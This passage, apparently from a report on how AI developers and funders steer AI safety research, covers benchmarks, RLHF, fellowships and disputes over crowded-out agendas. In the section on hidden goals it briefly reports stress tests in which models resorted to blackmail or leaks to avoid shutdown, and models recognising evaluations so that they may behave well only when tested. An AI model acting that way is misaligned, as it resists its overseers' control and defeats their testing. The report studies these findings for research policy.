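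The result is weaker evidence about the research that uses these tests. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight. An experiment might test whether a person who cannot answer the questions can still tell when a model's answer is wrong. The questions only need to be hard for that purpose, so their correlation with ability doesn't make the experiment capability research. Ren and colleagues similarly say that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can be useful for comparing methods on one model but mostly tracks accuracy across different models.

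The models in the study are also more than two years old, and the correlations may have changed. The most useful part of the study is probably its method, which a funder could apply to any test an applicant proposes to use.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example of a safety topic that became a commercial one. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later became a standard way to turn a raw language model into a helpful chatbot.

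A keyword search for papers on the subject, including related ways of training models on preferences, returns 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. That is about 71 times as many, a far steeper rise than for AI safety papers as a whole.

This is weaker evidence of channelling than it first appears. Developers did much of the early work themselves, and it made up the largest group in Delaney and colleagues' count. Many of the later papers probably came from mainstream machine learning researchers who had no safety agenda to give up. Showing that the topic drew people away from other safety work would require following individual researchers from before 2021.

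The case does show that outside funders need to distinguish between methods within a topic. Delaney and colleagues expected developers to keep improving methods that quickly make products better and to give less attention to more speculative ones, such as debate. Charitable funding for routine improvements would be close to a subsidy for developers. Funding for debate is easier to defend, even though developers would also benefit if it worked.

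### Jailbreak defences

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Defences against jailbreaks help developers avoid bad publicity and sell to cautious customers, so developers have good reasons to pay for this work. Delaney and colleagues suspected that developers did more of it than appeared in the ten robustness papers, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it.

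If a chatbot refuses to help someone build a biological weapon, the public benefits as well as the developer. Better defences don't always make a product more attractive, since a more cautious model may perform worse on ordinary requests. Outsiders can also embarrass a developer by finding new jailbreaks. Open Philanthropy asked for attacks as well as defences in its 2025 call, which is evidence against the claim that funders only want work that flatters developers.

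The complaint that outside research subsidises AI companies is strongest for defences that suit one company's product and that the company would have built anyway, and weakest for attacks and for defences that anyone can use on open-weight models.

### Tests for hidden goals

Tests for hidden goals are the best evidence against the complaint that some safety research is neglected. Delaney and colleagues predicted that developers would avoid building deliberately misaligned models to study, because the results could alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal liability. They made a partial exception for Anthropic, which had pioneered the work.

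Developers have since published a good deal of such research, which suggests they are not trying to avoid the subject. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which one group hid a goal in a model and others tried to find it. In June it reported stress tests on 16 models in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. In September OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that made hidden misbehaviour about 30 times rarer but did not eliminate it.

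Developers may prefer some tests to others. Delaney and colleagues warn that a developer might design tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass, and that outside testers who depend on developers for business would have a reason to do the same. Even if every tester ignored that incentive, industrial selection could have a similar effect, because a developer could keep hiring testers whose honest methods find fewer problems.

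A short test can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, had recognised that it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with fewer than 1% of real conversations. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

### Harm after deployment

The complaint about neglect is most convincing for studies of what happens once people use AI products. Developers can see how millions of people use their models, when safeguards fail and which users come back every day. Outside researchers usually have to work from press reports, small collections of old conversations and their own experiments. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies with the best data also face the greatest risks, including lawsuits, from publishing what it shows.

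If a developer keeps the data private, researchers will choose questions they can answer without it, so the developer doesn't need to discourage anyone. When a developer shares findings, it still chooses what to measure. Strauss and colleagues complain that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build products on its models.

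The gap has other explanations. Strauss and colleagues partly blame existential-risk thinking, which directs attention to the model itself and to rare catastrophes. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone will consider addictive chatbots a lower priority, even without a developer steering them to that view. Many of the field's funders share this view.

Practical difficulties also influence what outside researchers study. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why so few studies involve people (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026). The main barriers were time, money and finding participants. Technical researchers also tended to value such studies less than researchers in other fields did. These barriers would remain even if every developer opened its records, though funders could remove some fairly easily.

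The gap may be narrowing, since researchers have recently run large experiments on emotional dependence and on flattery by chatbots. Anthropic's offer of $200 million to social scientists could narrow it faster. The offer would also give the company far more opportunity to choose among researchers who study its effects on society, so how it chooses recipients deserves close attention.

### The case for being useful to developers

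Developers and funders have a good reply to much of this criticism. Only the company that runs a closed model can change its training, monitor its internal activity or stop it from acting, so a method that no developer can use will not make those models safer, however independent its inventor is. Anthropic said it wanted research that developers would find useful, which is the purpose of most technical safety research.

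Developers can identify research gaps without dictating what outsiders study. Developers have limited staff, and Delaney and colleagues argue that funders who ignore what developers are already doing may waste money duplicating it. If a developer says it would use a method but has no plans to develop it, outsiders learn where their work might matter most. They remain free to ignore the advice, since no grant depends on it.

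This reply is a good answer to the claim that usefulness is itself suspicious, but a weaker answer to the complaint that some research is neglected, because a developer is unlikely to list research that would give regulators a reason to delay its next model. Outsiders need other sources of advice for that kind of work.

Delaney and colleagues note that control research would make AI systems more useful mainly by allowing developers to deploy models they could not otherwise trust. Better control reduces the danger if a developer would have released a dangerous model anyway, but it may bring the danger forward if the developer would have waited. People who disagree about whether such work serves the public or the developer often disagree about what the developer would have done without it.

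### Evidence that would separate steering from gap-filling

The most informative evidence would be how developers treat researchers who publish bad news. Drug companies dropped Winkle after he found deadly side effects. If AI developers are steering research, teams that report serious problems should lose credits, early access or contracts more often than equally capable teams that report good news. If developers mainly want help with neglected problems, renewal should depend much more on the quality of the work than on its findings. Developers have the records needed to check this, and an outside auditor could compare them without publishing anyone's application.

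Data on developers' own spending would help test the complaint that outside research subsidizes them. If a company cuts its team on a topic soon after outsiders take it up, the outsiders have probably saved it money. If the company had no such team and starts one after outsiders show that a method works, the outsiders have filled a gap. Delaney and colleagues expected control research to follow the second pattern. Published papers give only a rough idea of which is happening, since companies can keep useful results private.

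A developer could test how much secrecy explains the shortage of research on deployed products by giving some qualified applicants access to protected usage data and comparing their later work with that of similarly qualified applicants who did not get it. Choosing the recipients by lottery would make the comparison fair and prevent the developer from picking the researchers whose methods it liked best.

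## Fellowships and hiring as an influence on topics

A developer can influence outside research through the kinds of researchers it hires, even if it publishes no list of research topics and gives no grants. People who want a job in AI safety find out which skills employers look for, then choose projects that show those skills.

Suppose 50 newcomers work on monitoring AI models and 50 equally able ones work on mathematical theory. Employers hire 20 of the monitoring researchers and five of the theorists, and everyone else leaves the field. Nobody has changed topic, but 80% of those who remain work on monitoring. Some of them later become mentors and offer newcomers projects like their own, much as productive scientists passed on their methods in Holman and Bruner's model. The shift will be larger if newcomers notice the difference in hiring and switch to monitoring before they apply.

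Fellowships closely link a researcher's choice of topic to their job prospects, because the mentor who offers a fellow a project may also be a future employer, or may write the reference that gets the fellow hired elsewhere.

### The main programmes in 2026

MATS, an independent nonprofit, runs the largest fellowship in technical AI safety. It began in late 2021 as a pilot with about five participants. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers from a pool of about 2,200 applicants. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and MATS has said it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview.

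Two developers now fund their own programmes. Anthropic planned a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows and has since taken more than 200. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot in April, and its first cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | mainly philanthropists | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who mentors | staff of developers, nonprofits and funders | mostly Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
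| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 4 months | about 5 months |
| Fellows | about 120 in summer 2026 | over 200 since early 2025 | not announced |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | monthly, amount not announced |

The stipend Anthropic advertised for its mid-2026 fellowship cohorts comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS pays in cash. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows get credits but no access to internal systems. Fellows at both companies therefore have much the same access to the models as other outside researchers, but they work on problems that the company's staff have helped to choose.

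### How fellows get their topics

At MATS, the choice of topics starts with the choice of mentors. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January 2026 that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates everyone who applies to be a mentor. He said MATS then adds some mentors for variety because it thinks the committee may have some biases.

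In the programme then under way, about 27% of the work was on evaluations, 26% on interpretability and 18% on oversight and control. These subjects, which together make up 71%, are roughly the ones shared by all four priority lists compared earlier. Another 12% was on "agency", which includes theoretical work on what agents are and how they cooperate. A fellow who wants to do theory can therefore find a mentor, but has fewer to choose from.

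MATS also favours applicants who already work on something close to what its mentors offer. For the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS ranked people by this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

The formula first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects the mentors wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with 8 out of 10 on everything would score 8 overall with a direct match and 6.4 with a distant one. Mentors have good reason to want people who can start quickly, since they have only about three months, but the formula makes it harder for outsiders with unfamiliar ideas to get in.

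Once accepted, fellows have very different amounts of freedom to choose their topics. In the autumn 2026 MATS programme, one group of Anthropic mentors opens with a "Project Pitch Session". Fellows try out projects for about a week, then submit their preferences. They can pitch their own ideas, but whoever pitched an assigned project becomes its main mentor. In a group that studies scheming (AI systems that secretly work against their developers), the mentors set the overall direction. A biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude" and welcomes ideas the mentor has not considered.

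Anthropic is more explicit about whose priorities guide research in its own programme. Fellows work on questions "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities", and choose among projects that mentors pitch. One fellow developed a quick way to block new kinds of jailbreak, and the method became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's models. But fellows also ran the blackmail stress tests mentioned earlier, which were not good publicity for Anthropic.

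### What employers reward

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that experienced supervisors were scarce, so organisations avoided hiring anyone who would need much supervision. To identify candidates who would need little, they relied mainly on having worked with them or on a strong reference from a researcher they trusted. They valued these more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

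Most technical teams wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people who quickly run experiments within an established agenda. They had much less demand for "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research. According to Kidd, almost nobody hires connectors, because the good ones already lead organisations.

A fellow has two reasons to join an existing agenda: the work will demonstrate the skills that employers want, and the mentor will be able to judge it. A fellow who spends three months on an original idea instead may have nothing to show at the end, and the mentor may be unable to tell whether the idea was bad or just unfinished. One MATS mentor has said publicly that legible projects do more for fellows' careers, even when mentors want fellows to think carefully. The mentor responded by choosing fellows who seemed content to sit and think.

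This result can occur without anyone intending it. MATS itself suggests that the field might gain more from producing people who set agendas than from producing more people to work on existing ones, although most of the employers it interviewed were asking for the latter.

### Where fellows go

Anthropic is the only developer with a placement record for its own fellowship programme, since OpenAI's first fellows have not finished. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work there full-time. That would be about 70 people if the rate applied to all 200 fellows, though some may still be on the programme. In 2025 a member of Anthropic's safety staff said that the fellowship, alongside MATS, was probably the main way the company recruited for safety roles.

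MATS publishes more figures, but they are less useful for this question.

| Group | What they were doing |
|---|---|
| MATS alumni who finished before 2026 | 75% working in AI safety or security; 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups |
| 72 alumni who answered a 2024 survey | 49% employed or interning in alignment or control; 29% doing alignment research independently; 1.4% working on capabilities |
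| 36 fellows on an extension in 2024 | 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months; another 22% doing some related work |

The first row comes from the MATS advertisement for its next cohort, the second from the MATS alumni survey, and the third from the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. None of these totals separates developers from nonprofits, governments and universities. In 2025 MATS announced that more than 200 alumni worked at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Redwood Research. Critics who fear that MATS supplies staff to developers could cite that number, as could donors who hope it supplies staff to the organisations that scrutinise them.

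Critics most fear that alumni will go into "capabilities" work, which makes models more powerful. The 1.4% of alumni reported to be doing such work was one person out of 72. Two late replies raised the number to three, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. MATS later put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at about 8 to 1, which implies a much larger share in capabilities than 1.4%. Separately, an analyst made a rough count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 30 worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams.

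### What the figures leave out

The 2024 survey received replies from 72 of about 157 alumni (46%). Of those who replied, about 56 (78%) were doing alignment work of some kind. The share among all alumni could range from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but successful alumni may have been more willing to reply. MATS gives the same warning about a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

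The totals don't show how many people left a programme early, and they may count the same career more than once. Of the 647 alumni counted, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes could each report the same job as a success.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns what fellows would have done without MATS. In 2024, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is useful, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. Kidd argues that many rejected applicants are skilled researchers or engineers who cannot find anything better, which would make the programme's effect large. Kidd also says that an independent analysis would be preferable to an internal one.

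Such an analysis should be feasible because each group of mentors at MATS ranks its applicants, makes offers to those at the top and puts others on a waiting list. As suggested earlier for grants, an evaluator could compare applicants who narrowly received an offer with those who narrowly missed one, looking at both their later employers and their topics. MATS has at least started to improve its records by advertising for someone to clean and verify its data on outcomes (*Impact Analyst*).

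### Whether donors subsidise developers' recruitment

Critics who accept these figures at face value still object to who benefits. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Donors fund AI safety partly because they don't trust developers to manage the risks alone.
2. The same donors pay to find and train researchers, whom developers' staff can supervise for several months before deciding whether to hire them.
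3. Developers could afford to do this themselves.
4. The donors therefore save developers money, and take some of the best people away from the organisations that might hold developers to account.

The third step is easy to defend, since Anthropic already pays its own fellows more than MATS does. Donors also spend sizeable sums. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records two grants worth $3,382,029 for earlier programmes. MATS also seems to regard working at a developer as a natural next step for its alumni. Its new Residency supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months, and the intended applicants for one track include MATS "alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

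The fourth step is more doubtful. Defenders reply that safety staff inside developers may matter most, since outsiders cannot change a closed model themselves. If so, a donor who wants safer models has good reason to pay for training those staff. But the employers MATS interviewed distinguished between research jobs and jobs putting safety methods into products, and developers fill the product jobs mostly from their existing engineers. Fellows who join a developer are therefore more likely to do research, some of which they could have done outside. The defenders' argument is strongest for research that needs internal access.

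Defenders also point to the organisations that alumni have started. MATS counts more than 30 such initiatives. One respondent to its 2024 survey said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus thought that something like its agenda would have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. These are self-reports, but a single outside tester like Apollo could plausibly do more to check developers than several extra employees working for them would.

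Funders' staff also mentor fellows. At MATS, four members of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team offer places for junior grantmakers, who investigate grants, help to start new organisations and approach researchers about neglected work. The programme therefore also trains people to work for funders of outside research. This training does not necessarily make the field more varied, because these fellows learn to apply one funder's judgement.

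Another defence is that a programme can improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers even if half its participants go into capabilities. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, sending 500 more to each side would reduce the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio may be the wrong thing to measure. If the 500 extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, everyone working on safety has a year less to prepare.

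Donors probably subsidise some recruitment by AI developers. Whether they should stop depends on how many alumni join developers and what they do there. MATS could show how many join by publishing a breakdown of its alumni by employer and role.

### Moving people and changing questions

Fellowships could lead researchers to take jobs at AI developers, and they could change which questions researchers study. People who argue about fellowships often conflate these two effects, but either could occur without the other. A fellow who already studies monitoring might join Anthropic and continue the same work. Another might switch from theory to evaluations to suit a mentor at a nonprofit, and never work for a developer.

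Anthropic's programme is clearly a recruiting route, since over a third of participants join the company, even if some of them would have been hired anyway. MATS is plausibly one too, but its figures cannot show how many participants go on to work for AI developers.

The second claim has less direct support, though the mechanism is clearer. Mentors define most projects, employers want people who extend existing agendas, and most fellowship places are in a few popular subjects. One alumnus told MATS of returning to a doctorate at Imperial College and trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without the fellowship. The next section considers some researchers who say they gave up theory because the jobs were in other areas.

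None of this shows how many fellows changed topic, or whether they did so to get a job or because they found a mentor's reasons convincing. MATS could learn more by comparing the interests people state when they first apply with what they study two years later, both for fellows and for people on the waiting list.

The job market may also start to favour different work. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. If employers act on that forecast, fellows will have more reason to propose their own agendas. MATS had not formally checked how accurate the forecasts in its similar 2024 report were.

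## Whether dissenting agendas are crowded out

Researchers whose agendas attract few jobs or grants sometimes blame the popularity of other work. They may be right, but an agenda can also stay small because few people find it convincing. Crowding out means that support for one agenda makes another lose something it would otherwise have had. The loss can take three forms:

- **Money:** a funder pays for one agenda with money that would have gone to another.
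- **People:** researchers leave an agenda, or never start on it, because other work pays better or offers more jobs.
- **Standing:** other people take an agenda less seriously, or assume that somebody else is already supporting it.

An agenda can suffer one of these losses without the others. When a large funder enters the field, a group of theorists might keep all its grants but lose its two best members to a richer team. Or it might keep its members but lose a small donor who thinks technical research now gets enough money from the large funder.

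A rejected application does not prove that a dissenting agenda has been crowded out. Suppose a funder turns down a request for $300,000 to study the theory of AI agents and gives the money to a team that tests chatbots. If the funder has a fixed budget, theory has lost funding to testing, but not if the funder would otherwise have left the money unspent. The proposal may also have been weak. Finding out whether theory lost researchers or standing would require checking what the applicant worked on next and whether other donors lost interest after hearing about the refusal.

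Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient Giving works on AI governance, similarly wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that the funder declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees. He added that people can't infer its reasons from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. If so, the funder could correct many of those guesses by publishing its reasons.

### Theory and new approaches

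The 2025 call for technical research from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, is the clearest record of which topics it wanted to encourage. Among the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy marked its favourites and those where it would hold proposals to a high standard.

| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks on models and defences against them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
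| Understanding models' internals | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy was open to some theoretical work, since one of its eight favourites, estimating how often a model will do something terrible but very rare, is largely theoretical. Suppose a model sabotages its user in one conversation in a billion. A developer who tests a million random conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this once, yet the model would do it about once a day if it handled a billion conversations daily. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use what they know about a model's internal structure to estimate the probability without having to find an example.

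The high bar applied to proposals that are harder to judge or further from current practice. Applicants proposing more transparent model designs had to aim for a working language model at least as good as Pythia, a family of small open models. Anyone proposing a "moonshot" for aligning systems far beyond human ability had to explain how it would deal with scheming. The third high-bar area, conceptual research, included work on which approaches show the most promise. Someone who thought the funder had misunderstood the whole problem would probably have had to apply in this area and meet the high bar.

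Delaney and colleagues argue that funders should often back moonshots, because it is hard to predict which research will succeed and a few successes could matter enormously. A funder can follow this advice and still set a high bar if it accepts that most of its moonshots will fail. The bar becomes a problem if evaluators demand early evidence that only conventional projects can supply.

Some critics go further and say that the shortage of theory could make the funder's technical grants harmful overall. Their argument has five steps:

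1. The funder is counting on AI systems of roughly human ability to do much of the research needed to align stronger ones.
2. People cannot safely hand over this research unless they understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions.
3. That understanding has to come from mathematics and philosophy, which receive too little money.
4. Experimental safety work makes current models more useful, which speeds up AI development.
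5. Experiments without enough theory therefore bring the danger closer without providing the knowledge needed to deal with it.

Some funders support the plan in the first step. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, associates a version of it with Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it built up its AI programme.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. If people can check an AI's research piece by piece, they may be able to start without a complete theory and let the AI help develop one. But checking the pieces will not help much if the hardest part is knowing what to ask for. Critics also usually give too little support for the fourth step, because outside grants speed up AI only if developers would not soon have made the same improvements themselves.

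Open Philanthropy accepted part of the argument. It wrote that many techniques that might make early advanced AI safe seem likely to fail as systems become far more capable, and that the solution seems to require fundamental research. It added that such research often takes years or decades to produce usable methods. People who expect dangerous systems soon can therefore agree that fundamental research is necessary but doubt that it will produce those methods in time.

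Critics have less evidence that theory has lost people. One says that many promising researchers would rather do theory but are working on projects they expect to make no difference, because that is where the jobs are. The same critic reports meeting two who had more or less burned out as a result. This account is consistent with crowding out, but two second-hand cases cannot show how common it is, and some of these researchers might have left the field altogether without the experimental jobs.

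### Ambitious research

Theory is one kind of what researchers call ambitious work, which tries to solve a fundamental problem instead of slightly improving an existing method. Braun, who studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in May 2026 that job and funding incentives "are biased against research ambition". He wanted to celebrate people who had taken risks on ambitious projects that did not work out. His examples of valuable ambitious work included the theory of deep learning, some interpretability, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason.

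Braun later explained that all the directions he had named were funded to some extent, but that ambitious researchers give up a lot to pursue them. He guessed, for example, that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, could earn at least ten times as much by joining a developer and doing less ambitious safety work. He did not claim that grantmakers could easily fix the problem. Projects without short-term milestones are hard to assess in any field, especially when the applicant has no obvious track record.

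One researcher who replied agreed with Braun about jobs, because many are at AI companies that push people towards whatever is important at the moment, but disagreed about funding. The same researcher thought interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety because of what the people working on it could have done instead. This is also a claim about crowding out, but here the ambitious agenda is accused of taking people from more practical work. Ambitious research can evidently be popular enough to draw people away from other work.

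A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the past year to people who wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, knew the literature on LessWrong very well, and were using mathematics to seek stronger guarantees of safety. This was more than the funder had spent on its two main funding calls in 2023 and 2024. It is also more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025, and about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants that year, though the periods differ and some of the money had not yet gone out.

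These figures make it hard to argue that the largest funder now refuses to pay for mathematical approaches. They are weaker evidence about earlier years because, according to the grantmaker, many of the grants were only a few months old. A theorist who gave up in 2023 would not have benefited. The figures also cover people who already know the field's literature, so they are weak evidence about how the funder treats outsiders. The grantmaker did not claim that $40 million was enough, or that it settled whether funders discourage ambition.

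Other replies to Braun suggested why ambitious proposals might be hard to fund even when funders are sympathetic. One person estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many of these proposals. Those people tend to have strong opinions and projects of their own, so a proposal may go to someone who understands it well but prefers a rival idea. Braun said that leading interpretability researchers receive far fewer requests to assess funding proposals than they could handle, so funders could at least get more opinions on each one.

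Others doubted that incentives were the main problem. Ambitious research is harder to do well, and the people most eager to try it often have the least experience. A researcher who insists on solving everything at once may also ignore a promising result because it is unclear how to scale it up. If this is right, a higher bar for ambitious proposals could be sensible, and some of the research that was never done would not have been very good.

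### Calls to slow or halt AI development

Advocates who want to slow or stop AI development have a different complaint, that funders prefer research to politics. Advocacy competes with research for the same donors. Support for campaigners also affects which research seems worth doing, since few people will study how to enforce a halt if nobody is campaigning for one.

A critic who used to lead an advocacy group estimated that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate. The critic put the ratio on the funders' own teams at about four academic-style thinkers to one political advocate, and argued that grantmakers favour the kind of work they understand. As a result, the critic said, researchers have produced a dozen good policy ideas that nobody is turning into bills or promoting to legislators. Other critics say the largest funder is reluctant to support anyone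 who tries to stop the AI companies.

The ratios are consistent with bias but do not prove it. Grantmakers with research backgrounds might prefer research because it is familiar, or funders might have hired them because they had already decided to support research. The critic also had a personal stake, having sought money from these funders. Nobody knows the right ratio, but three researchers per advocate looks high if the field already has more proposals than it can promote.

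The critic wanted funders to publish written criteria and score each application against them, as large public grant programmes often do. One programme for homeless people, for instance, gave applicants up to three points for enrolling their clients in health insurance. Published scores would help show whether advocacy proposals lose because they are weak or because grantmakers dislike advocacy. But a scheme that rewards measurable results could further disadvantage the ambitious researchers Braun described, who may have nothing to measure for years.

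Commenting as lukeprog, Muehlhauser says he has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power. He thinks people with even stronger views should argue for them loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk is a lack of political will. But he also believes that public argument is a small part of the work, and that most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years.

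So at least one senior grantmaker agrees with the advocates that the danger is serious but disagrees with them about strategy. That does not answer the complaint about money, since a funder can encourage people to speak without paying them. Muehlhauser also said in his 2024 post that his organisation funds people who disagree with it and with one another, and that several grantees regularly criticise leading AI companies. This suggests that the funder does not reject all criticism of developers, though criticising a company is much less radical than campaigning to stop it.

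Campos and Schiff suggest that technical research may also have crowded out campaigning less directly. The field's founders mostly described AI risk as a technical problem. If the solution is advanced computer science, ordinary people have little to contribute, whereas the animal welfare movement could ask them to change what they ate. Henry Spira, an early campaigner in that movement, threatened companies with bad publicity and then negotiated with their staff, which let him win changes with few resources. A movement made up mainly of researchers is less able to make such threats.

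Radical campaigners can change how moderate ones are received, which is known as the "radical flank effect". A company may prefer to negotiate with a moderate group once a radical one is protesting outside. If so, a funder that supports only moderates loses some of the benefit of its grants. Radicals can also discredit everyone on their side, and researchers still debate which effect is more common. A funder that avoids radical groups could therefore be protecting its other grantees or weakening them.

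Calls for a pause have at least reached the public without depending on Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for one, received $10 million from Elon Musk soon after it was founded. The letter drew major news coverage and signatures from leading scientists. Advocates may still have far less money than researchers, but it is hard to argue that the popularity of technical research has kept their case from being heard.

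### Ethics and present-day harms

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Many of them accuse AI safety of crowding out their work, arguing that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the "distraction argument". Some safety researchers reply that a catastrophe would be so much worse than these harms that it deserves priority even if it is less likely.

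Roytburg and Miller examined the papers at 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then classified each by whether it contained safety keywords, ethics keywords or both.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

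These conferences published slightly more papers on ethics than on safety, so safety research had not crowded ethics research out of them. The comparison is rough, because two of the three specialist conferences focus mainly on ethics, and the study leaves out preprints and online forums, where safety researchers publish a lot of their work. The study also cannot show how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had remained a small field.

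Roytburg and Miller set out to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They report that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same community. Five steps through a chain of co-authors connected 17% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with about 22% if the labels were assigned at random. The two groups are further apart than chance would predict.

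The safety and ethics communities are not completely separate, though. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, although a single shared term could be enough to qualify someone. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few authors provide most of the links between the communities. The best-connected 1% lie on 58% of the shortest paths. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than a split between safety and ethics.

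The separation between AI safety and AI ethics can be a reason to doubt that one field has taken the other's money. Roytburg and Miller say that the two communities have separate funding streams, conferences and university departments. If a donor to AI safety would never have funded research on discrimination, that donor's grants take no money directly from ethics researchers. Crowding out is more plausible with funders that might support either field, such as governments, and with public attention, which everyone competes for.

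AI ethics had considerable standing before AI safety became prominent. Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethics, which is unusual success for a young policy area. They also say that competition for attention caused resentment in 2023. Some ethics researchers criticised Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology's dangers, for not reacting the same way when the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru was forced out of the company. Several leading ethics researchers also attacked the call for a pause for emphasising extinction, although Gebru had wanted to start a "Slow AI" movement.

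Researchers could test whether ethics has since lost ground by tracking government grants, academic jobs and policy documents from before ChatGPT's release to the present. A fall in ethics jobs at universities that were hiring safety researchers would be much better evidence of crowding out than the separation between two groups of co-authors.

### The dispute over reputation

Some researchers believe that Open Philanthropy refused them for reasons that had little to do with their research. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argues that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could support. On his account, even a good project with little risk of embarrassment could be ruled out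 if the low risk wasn't obvious, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) to argue for exceptions.

The hosts warn listeners that the episode is one-sided. They invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead, which they read out at the end.

The donors have narrowed their interests. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would leave several small causes, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would not expand into new ones in the near future. It declined to fund research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. Muehlhauser has confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, though he said his team's difficulty was finding good projects of this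 kind, not other donors.

The two sides disagree about the reasons for the change and its extent. Habryka says that the funder excluded whole organisations because of the ideas or people associated with them, even when they wanted money for something else. Moskovitz objected that his critics had attributed everything to concern about publicity. He said that defending grants also took energy and attention, which he had less of than money, and that he felt responsible for what his money supported. He accepted critics' reports that his decisions had made some people more cautious, but said he had not intended this.

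A listener commenting on the episode suggested another explanation, that Moskovitz may have had a moral objection to some of the views that Lightcone and its community tolerated, and might have stopped giving even if nobody else had noticed. Researchers would lose the same grants under either explanation, but if the objection is moral, they could not win the money back by showing that a project is unlikely to attract bad press.

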